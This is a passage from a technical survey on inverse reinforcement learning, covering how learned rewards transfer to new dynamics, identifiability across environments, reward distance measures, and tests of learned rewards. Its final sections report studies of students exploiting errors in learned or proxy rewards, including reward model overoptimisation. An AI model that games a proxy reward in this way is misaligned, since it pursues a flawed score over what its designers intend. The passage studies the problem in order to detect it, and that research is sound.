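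However, the new condition cannot be sufficient. Suppose the states form a loop and both of the expert's actions move it to the next state. The loop has the required rank, but every reward fits the expert's behaviour because both actions have the same effect. The inferred reward could then be wrong once the actions have different effects. Decomposability correctly excludes the loop, because no state in it leads to two others. The random matrices also let almost any state lead directly to any other, unlike most environments, such as mazes.

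### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and four actions, where taking any action in one state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a student trained on it under new random dynamics acted optimally. When the learned reward also depended on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and a student trained on it under new dynamics did only slightly better than random.

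The next two tests used continuous movement. In a maze, the expert had to go round a wall on the left, and the new student had to go round it on the right. In the other, the expert was an ant with four working legs, and the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The original ant ran sideways, while the disabled one had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

The paper's results below are averaged over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that compares whole trajectories instead of single steps, and GAIL is an imitation method that learns a policy but not a reusable reward.

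| What the new student received | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward did no better than the copied policy, because it led the student along the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the ant, the state-only reward closed about half the gap between the copied policy and the true reward, but it was the only learned reward in the table that got the ant to move forwards.

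### What a reward on states leaves out

The ant's true reward includes a penalty for large joint forces that depends on the action, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) attribute the shortfall to this in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their own runs, ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

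Leaving actions out of the reward also lowers scores when the dynamics stay the same. On HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811.2 for the expert. Qureshi and colleagues found a larger difference, 1,826 against 121. The state-action reward therefore reproduced the expert's behaviour better in the original environment, but it failed in the moved maze and on the disabled ant.

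Their method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on the action. It replaces the freely learned $h$ with an estimate of empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence where it goes next. It also pushes the student towards states with high empowerment, to discourage it from merely repeating the demonstrations. On the disabled ant, EAIRL's reward scored 348.4, compared with 175.5 for state-only AIRL, 46.1 for state-action AIRL and 432.7 for the true reward. The difference was smaller in the moved maze, where EAIRL scored −7.01, compared with −8.07 for state-only AIRL and −4.98 for the true reward.

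It is not clear why EAIRL's reward transfers so well. If $f$ still approaches the advantage, subtracting an empowerment-based bonus leaves the rest of the old environment's shaping in the reward. This argument is not conclusive, because the push towards high empowerment changes what the student learns. But EAIRL has no guarantee like AIRL's, and its evidence for transfer comes from two tasks.

### Hiding the dynamics from the discriminator

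In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tried to keep useful information about actions while removing information about their consequences. In their method, DARL, one network compresses the state, another compresses the action, and the discriminator receives only the compressed versions. Training penalises any information these versions carry about the next state.

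In the two-action example, $a$ and $b$ differ only in where they lead, so a perfect compression would erase the difference between them. The discriminator could then tell expert from student only by the states they visited, as in AIRL's state-only version. With a robot, the method would ideally keep the size of a force so that the reward can discourage wasted force. But a larger force also moves a limb further, so its size helps to predict the next state. The penalty must therefore be neither too weak nor too strong. On HalfCheetah, students without the penalty learned in the original environment but learned nothing under changed dynamics, while too strong a penalty removed information that the reward needed.

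DARL also addresses a weakness of adversarial training that is unrelated to dynamics. A discriminator trains against a student that keeps improving, so it may stop scoring a beginner's behaviour correctly. Luo and colleagues tested this by saving GAIL discriminators throughout training and using them to score a separate agent that was learning from scratch. The final discriminator gave higher rewards to that agent's early, clumsy behaviour than to its later, skilled behaviour, so its reward would mislead a new student from the start. DARL instead averages the rewards from discriminators saved every five iterations.

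The main test used four simulated robots under 20 randomly chosen strengths of gravity. The researchers measured reward consistency, the share of a student's updates for which the learned and true rewards agreed on whether the policy had improved. A reward unrelated to the true one would agree about half the time.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
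| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Each reward was tested on how well it evaluated the policies trained on it, so the tests differed between methods. But the students' true returns support the same conclusion. Students trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while the other adversarial methods failed to train a useful policy. Changing gravity is a milder test than disabling two legs or swapping controls, because each joint still moves the same limb in the same direction.

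### A bad reward or a bad student

When a transferred reward gives poor results, the cause may be the reward or the student that trains on it. Arnob replaced AIRL's learning algorithm with SAC, which reuses old experience and so needs fewer steps. Students trained on the resulting state-only reward solved the moved maze, though results varied a lot between runs. Retraining the disabled ant on such a reward failed.

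SAC with the true reward reached an average return of 1,089 on the same disabled ant, so the algorithm could learn the task. But in the transfer tests the student began with the policy it had learned on the original task, which made it explore too little. Starting maze episodes from varied positions improved the results and made them steadier. The old policy, as well as the reward, may therefore have contributed to the ant's failure. Arnob suggests another possible reason, that the particular leg lengths in the original test happened to suit AIRL.

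In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) also ran AIRL with SAC and found that it performed poorly on standard tasks even after much tuning. Their alternative directly adjusts a state-only reward until a student trained on it visits the same states as the expert, rather than using the discriminator as the reward. The finished reward should therefore also work for a student starting from scratch.

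Zhang and colleagues tried SAC and PPO both for learning the reward and for training the new student, on three pairs of mazes and two altered ants. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, while those learned with PPO, which trains only on fresh experience, transferred well. The best combination used PPO to learn the reward and SAC to train the new student, and in all five cases it came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in transfer to the extra variance from reweighting old experience, but SAC does not normally reweight it, so this explanation is doubtful. The experiment still suggests that some of AIRL's reported failures came from the choice of algorithm and not from the state-only reward.

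### Keeping the shaping for later

AIRL learns a reward $g$ and a potential $h$ separately, so anyone who keeps both can choose how much shaping to reuse. In the original environment, a student can train on $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ and benefit from the expert's values at every step. In a new environment, this sum still has the same optimal policy as $g$, provided that the shaping term $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ uses the states actually reached and $h$ is zero wherever an episode ends.

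The bonus may still slow the student down, because $h$ contains the values of the old environment. In the moved maze, these values rise towards the old opening and would first lead the student to a dead end. Discarding $h$ avoids this, but the student then learns from $g$ alone, which may reward little besides the goal. After a small change, most of the old values are still roughly right, so keeping $h$ is more likely to help. Luo and colleagues found that, under altered gravity, students sometimes learned faster from DARL's reward than from the true one, which suggests that some shaping can remain useful after a mild change.

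Demonstrations from more than one environment can show whether the reward is for actions or for the states they lead to, without assuming a state-only reward. If an expert chooses $a$ before the swap and $b$ after it, the reward must be in $x$. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics, and a reward learned from two or more experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any change. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which environments to collect them in.

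## How many environments it takes to learn a transferable reward

Demonstrations from one environment usually fit many rewards, and some of these fail when the dynamics change. How badly they can fail depends on which rewards we consider.

### What one environment leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state. Suppose we have unlimited demonstrations from the expert that AIRL assumes, who chooses actions partly at random by the softmax rule. In the original environment, every reward that fits these demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so it doesn't matter which one we learn. But after any change to the dynamics, even a slight one in a single state, rewards that fit equally well can favour different policies.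 Some of these rewards are then as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around. The floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. The other three actions slip in the same way. The numbers below are one possible choice for this example.

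| Step taken | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. An observer therefore can't distinguish the two rewards from any behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor the agent takes only straight steps, so it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

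A new discount factor can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour through another state, and we add 90 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. At a discount factor of 0.9 the changes cancel, because $90-0.9\times100=0$. At 0.8 the detour gains 10, which may be enough to change the best route. Larger changes to the rewards would distort the choice more.

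This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' theorem, which covers only rewards that depend on the state. Both rewards in the slippery grid also depend on the step taken, so the theorem excludes them. As Skalse and Abate point out, such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

A milder restriction lets the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state. This rules out the slippery-floor example, but it still leaves one unknown number for every state. If the expert follows the softmax rule with temperature $\lambda$, which sets how random the choices are, the rewards that fit are

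$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $T$ gives the transition probabilities, and $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward that leads to the same behaviour.

One way to determine $v$ is to assume that we know part of the reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) assume that we know the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. For example, we might know that one particular action always earns nothing. The usual procedure estimates the reward and then trains on it in the new environment, so errors in the estimate pass directly into training. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of one such error. Their tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.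 If the assumed average is wrong, the result contains shaping that suits only the old dynamics.

### What a second environment adds

The alternative is to watch the expert in another environment. In the two-action example from the previous section, $a$ leads from the start state $s$ to $x$, where the reward is 1, and $b$ leads to $y$, where the reward is 0. An observer doesn't know these rewards, or whether the actions have rewards of their own. Let $d$ be how much more reward the agent gets for choosing $a$ than for choosing $b$, and let $w$ be how much more it gets in $x$ than in $y$.

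As before, the expert's log-odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are 0.9, the difference between the two Q-values. When the two actions swap destinations, the log-odds become −0.9. With the discount factor of 0.9, this gives two equations:

$$d+0.9\,w=0.9,\qquad d-0.9\,w=-0.9.$$

Adding the two equations gives $d=0$, so the actions themselves are worth the same. Subtracting the second from the first gives $w=1$, so $x$ is worth 1 more than $y$. The shaped reward that failed after the swap had $d=0.9$ and $w=0$, which satisfies the first equation but not the second.

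An expert who always took the better action would again reveal less, only that $0.9w$ is larger than any difference between the actions. The choice of second environment also matters. If $a$ still led to $x$ and $b$ to $y$, the second environment would only repeat the first equation, even if something else had changed.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way, and found that pairs of environments typically do. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of shaping. Two environments are not enough if some change to the reward, other than adding a constant, is potential-based shaping in both, even if the potentials differ.

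The swapped environments fail this condition, although they led to the right answer about $x$ and $y$. Every episode spends exactly one step in $s$, so the demonstrations provide no information about how good it is to be there. A learned reward with an extra 1 in $s$ would fit both sets of choices. Suppose action $b$ keeps the agent in $s$ in a third environment. Under the learned reward, staying in $s$ forever is worth 10 and leaving for $x$ is worth 1.9, so the student never leaves.

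### A test for any two environments

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation. Each environment has its own unknown function $v$, so two environments with $|S|$ states have $2|S|$ unknowns between them. The reward is the same in both, which gives one equation for each state and action. Write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the matrices of transition probabilities under action $a$, and stack the equations for all $m$ actions. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

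$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The rank counts the independent equations. It can never reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

In 100 trials with random transition probabilities, 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held for a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent's moves were random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

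The two environments can have the same dynamics as long as the experts use different discount factors. For this case, Rolland and colleagues derived a simpler condition on how transition probabilities differ between actions. When this condition holds, a single expert is also enough to determine a state-only reward. If transitions are deterministic, the condition amounts to decomposability, which Fu and colleagues' theorem requires.

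Some rewards remain ambiguous however many experts we observe. If the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather, a bonus for sunshine never changes what the agent does. Usually this doesn't matter, since the agent can't influence the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also worked out when a reward learned in two environments is good enough for a particular third one. Watching an expert in the third must add no information about the reward beyond what the first two gave.

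Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent and the wind's direction is part of the state. Experts under four wind patterns revealed as much about the reward as any number of such experts could. The reward was still ambiguous, but it trained an optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced. The researchers suspect that the number four comes from the number of wind directions.

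In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward fully. The reward learned from them still transferred to a market with much larger random shocks. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and capital, two experts were enough to determine it completely, including the constant.

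### When two environments are barely different

The rank condition assumes that we know each expert's exact action probabilities. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy it and still be almost useless for learning a transferable reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states, where the expert wants to be in the second. In the first environment, both actions always have the same effect. In the second, one action in one state has a slightly different effect from the others.

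That small difference satisfies the rank condition. But the expert has almost no influence over what happens, so it chooses actions almost at random. A reward with the opposite sign, which encourages the agent to avoid the second state, therefore explains the demonstrations nearly as well as the true reward, but it leads to bad behavior in a new environment where the actions have a large effect.

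A yes-or-no condition can't distinguish this case from a good pair of environments, so they replaced it with an angle. For each environment, the changes to the reward that leave the expert's behaviour the same form a subspace, like a line or plane through the origin. The subspaces for any two environments share one direction, which corresponds to adding a constant to the reward. The second principal angle, $\theta_2$, is the smallest angle between the subspaces after excluding that direction. The rank condition requires only that $\theta_2$ is not zero.

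Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the most by which either expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward. In any new environment, a student trained on that reward then loses at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of the true return, which here includes a bonus for random behaviour. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem. At an angle of 10 degrees the bound is about 66 times larger than at 90 degrees.

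The bound is far too loose to use for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. For softmax experts, it grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, it includes a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The angle is still useful for comparing pairs of environments. In a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned rewards transferred better to both a south wind and a windless grid with rearranged controls.

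For a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a guarantee that covers only similar dynamics. The loss in a new environment is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big(\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big),$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration. Here a small angle is good, because it means that the old and new environments hide nearly the same changes to the reward.

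$D$ explains why this result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that even tiny changes can cause large errors. The rewards that fit in their analysis can contain hidden terms of any size, and a large enough term turns a tiny mismatch in the dynamics into a large error, so limiting the size of the reward also limits the error.

### Large random environments

To show that large environments almost always meet their condition on the rank of $P-I$, Zhang and colleagues drew each row of the transition matrix $P$ uniformly at random from all possible probability distributions. One singular value of $P-I$ is then zero, and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. A singular value near zero would mean that the equations barely determine some part of the reward. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result. Adding walls moved the values further from 1, and wider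 walls moved them more.

These values are far from zero mostly because of the identity matrix $I$, which doesn't depend on the agent's actions. As the loop of states in the previous section showed, the condition can hold even if the actions have identical effects. In a random environment with 2,500 states, the effects are nearly identical. The average value of the next state typically differs between two actions by only about 3% of the spread in values across states. The expert is then nearly indifferent between actions, much as in the two-state example, so learning the reward would take a great many demonstrations.

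The analysis suggests that exact failures of identification are rare when transitions are random and dense, which fits Rolland and colleagues' 100 successful trials.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Someone collecting demonstrations can often choose the environment. Changing the friction in a simulator is easier than getting more of an expert's time. Villin and colleagues start with a fixed list of environments.

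1. Cycle through the list, collecting one or more demonstrations in each environment, until the reward estimate is reasonably reliable.
2. Fit one reward to all the demonstrations so far.
3. For each environment on the list, calculate how much a new demonstration there would add to what is already known.
4. Ask the expert for demonstrations in the environment that would add the most.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

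The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. In step 3, the information from environment $P$ is the curvature of the optimal value, $H_P=\nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta)$, which measures how strongly the best policy there responds to each change in the weights. Let $H_k$ be the sum of these matrices over the $k$ rounds so far. The method scores each environment by

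$$g_k(P)=\big\lVert H_k^{-1/2}\,H_P\,H_k^{-1/2}\big\rVert.$$

The score is high when the environment is informative about combinations of weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. (Where $H_k$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each, the worst loss in any environment on the list shrinks in proportion to $1/(nm)$, apart from logarithmic factors. A longer list lengthens the first phase but does not slow this rate. Environments outside the list may have a further error, because some parts of the reward can matter there without affecting behaviour in any listed environment. More demonstrations cannot reduce that error, so the list has to be varied enough.

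Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states. Each method collected 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and the table shows its worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments. In the first column, the ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the second, some were closely related and others were not.

| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
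|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped mainly when the list was uneven, because cycling through an uneven list wastes demonstrations on redundant environments. On the even list, using several environments instead of one made a bigger difference than choosing them actively. A reward learned in only one environment did worse than a copied policy in both columns, so inferring a reward had no benefit here without varied demonstrations.

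The largest saving came in a set of 100 small mazes with three goals, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling reached with 100. This version of active choice omitted the first phase that the proof relies on. The full method caught up with it only after about 60 demonstrations, which suggests that the theory requires more caution than the problem does.

The active method often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a softmax expert moves at random. This shows that all reachable squares are worth the same, which a demonstration of walking to a goal would show less clearly.

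### Neural rewards and human experts

All these results are for small environments with a finite number of states, and nearly all the tests used grids or random transition tables. The rewards that AIRL learns for simulated robots are neural networks over continuous states, with no fixed list of features. Villin and colleagues suggest using a network's last hidden layer as the features, but have not tested this. The guarantee would then depend on whether the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the network learns. The calculations also need accurate transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in these probabilities can change the matrix's rank, and they give a margin that the estimated matrix has to clear.

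Human experts are harder to learn from. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learned reward must rank every policy correctly, a method that assumes softmax choices can tolerate a wrong temperature but no other error. In the two-action example, a noisier expert might have log-odds of 0.45 and −0.45. We would infer that $x$ is worth 0.5 more than $y$ instead of 1, which doesn't change the best policy. But people also discount the future inconsistently, avoid risk and act from habit.

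Villin and colleagues allow for an imperfect expert by adding an error term proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This is less demanding than requiring a correct ranking of every policy, and small lapses need not ruin the result. But a consistent lapse can be mistaken for a preference. Suppose the expert's habit of choosing $a$ adds 0.3 to that action's log-odds in both environments, making them 1.2 and −0.6. The two equations then give $w=1$, which is correct, and $d=0.3$, which rewards the habit.

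A student trained on this reward would choose correctly in both original environments. But if $a$ led to $x$ 40% of the time and $b$ led to $x$ 60% of the time, the student would choose $a$ even though $b$ would truly be better by 0.18. Watching the same expert make this choice in more environments would not expose the mistake, because the habit would raise the odds of $a$ by the same amount every time, just as a real reward for choosing $a$ would.

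## Checking a learned reward or objective before relying on it

A learned reward can contain faults that more demonstrations would not reveal, so it needs other tests. The first is to try it on held-out data, which takes almost no compute. Later checks take more compute because most involve training new students, but they can reveal faults that held-out data cannot.

### Accuracy on held-out data

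Held-out data can show that a reward network had too little data or memorised its examples. It is a much weaker test of what happens when a student optimises the reward, because the student is trained towards states where the reward is high, including states where it is high by mistake.

Suppose a task has 1,000 states, all equally common in the data, with true rewards between 0 and 1. The learned reward is exact in 999 of them but gives 10 in the other, where the true reward is 0. The mean error is only 0.01. If the student can reach that state and stay there, the best policy under the learned reward will do so. With a discount factor of 0.9, the student then earns a true return near 0 when it could have earned up to 10. The regret is the true return lost by following the learned reward's best policy instead of the true best policy.

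A low enough error does rule this out. If every state makes up at least a share $p$ of the data and the mean error is $\varepsilon$, no single error can exceed $\varepsilon/p$, and the regret is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{p\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

The 2 is there because the reward may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the student chooses. In the example, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 would require a mean error of 0.00005, 200 times smaller than 0.01. In a large task, many states hardly ever appear in the data, so the required error is too small to achieve. Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the student for moving away from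 a reference policy.

The mismatch is easy to produce in practice. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to 52,326 pairwise comparisons of robot trajectories, then trained new policies on those rewards for a million steps.

| Simulated task | Reward's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
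|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were at fault, not the policy training, because each reward scored the failing policy above the successful one. Anyone who already has one good policy can run this check with little effort. Higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to better policies. When the comparisons contained simulated human error, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

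### Distances that ignore shaping

In a benchmark the true reward is available, so one can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the reward values without changing the best policy. Also, a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but rank policies in opposite order.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores scale and shaping. It first converts each reward to

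$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. Any shaping in $R$ also appears in the averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

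Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, even under new dynamics. The constant $K$ measures how thinly the sample covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. With 100 states, four actions and a uniform sample, $K$ can be as high as 40,000, which makes the multiplier 6.4 million at $\gamma=0.9$, before multiplying by $\lVert R\rVert_2$. The bound is too loose to estimate regret, but it shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does if the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies make.

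They tested EPIC in the movable-wall maze that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL. For each reward, the table gives its distance from the true reward under two samples of transitions, and the return under the true reward of new students trained on it.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
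| Fitted to reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance predicted which rewards would train good students, except for Mirage, which was designed as an exception. Mirage is the true reward plus an even larger payoff on the far side of the wall. Random moves rarely reached that spot, so the measured distance between Mirage and the true reward was small. Adding expert moves to the sample covered the far side of the wall and revealed the error. Like a test set, a reward distance can miss errors in situations that its sample rarely includes.

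EPIC also pairs states at random, including pairs that no single action could connect. A learned reward's training data contain no examples of a robot jumping across a room, so its output for such a transition is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, instead draw next states from a model of the environment, which gives a distance called DARD. On a simulated robot arm, students trained on a reward fitted to reward values earned 82.3, and students trained on one fitted to comparisons earned 32.8. EPIC gave the worse reward a slightly smaller distance from the true reward than the better one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly gave it a larger distance (0.064 against 0.050). DARD assumes the dynamics will stay much the same, and it becomes sensitive to noise where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards.

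Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One member replaces each reward by

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value function of some fixed policy, and then rescales the result. Two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. The worst possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. EPIC has no such guarantee, so a small EPIC distance can hide the loss of most of the available return. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

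The STARC distance between two rewards depends on the dynamics used to compute it, which matters for transfer. The two rewards on the slippery grid in the previous section have a STARC distance of zero under the slippery floor's dynamics, although they conflict on a dry floor. To detect the conflict, STARC has to be computed with the dynamics of the new environment, here the dry floor. EPIC can distinguish the two rewards without using the dynamics, provided its sample covers enough transitions.

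STARC distances are also hard to estimate in continuous environments. On a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. Their estimate for a random reward was higher, at 1.38, so the estimates could still rank rewards.

Outside benchmarks, the true reward is unknown, but researchers can still measure the distance between rewards learned from different data. A large distance shows that at least one of the rewards is wrong, but a small one may mean that they share a mistake. These distances do not apply to a learned loss or update rule, because it is not a reward function. The only way to test it is to train student agents with it.

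### A new student on the frozen reward

The next test is to freeze the learned reward, train a student on it from random parameters, and score that student by the designer's reward. The AIRL results in the maze show why this is necessary. The students trained alongside the two AIRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as with the true reward, but new students in the same maze had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. Fu and colleagues had successfully trained new students on a state-only AIRL reward in a similar maze, so a method that has produced one good reward can still produce bad ones.

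McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes of such failures in rewards learned from comparisons. An agent called the sampler trains on the reward while it is being learned, and its behaviour supplies the trajectories for comparison. On the running robot HalfCheetah, they varied the sampler's training from 1 to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the sampler performed better, but new students trained on the resulting reward performed worse.

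They suggest this happens because a well-trained sampler produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons provide little information about the bad and middling behaviour a new student starts with. This explanation fits Luo and colleagues' finding that GAIL's final discriminator misjudged beginners, but it remains a hypothesis, and McKinney and colleagues did not see the effect in small grid worlds.

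They did find another cause in one grid, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. Samplers spent little time in the outer room, and some reward networks gave its squares high rewards by accident. Many new students did worse than their samplers, some with returns near zero. Averaging five networks trained on resampled data reduced these accidental rewards, and every new student then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed much the same with one network or five, so their performance would not have shown that the reward had improved.

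Testing a learned reward on a new student matters most when the reward was learned alongside a single student, as in LIRPG. If the outer loop starts a new student in every lifetime, training already includes part of this test. A new student can also fail because its learning algorithm is unsuitable, so it helps to train another student with the same algorithm on the designer's reward and compare the two.

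### Longer and harder optimisation

A new student may pass because its training stops before it finds the reward's mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation continues. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they call over-optimisation.

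Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. With best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, and with reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bo}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The score falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at $e\approx2.7$ times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave higher gold scores. Penalising divergence during training acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold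 score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

The practical lesson is to plot the designer's score throughout training and keep the version of the student that scored highest. The same problem occurs in methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods.

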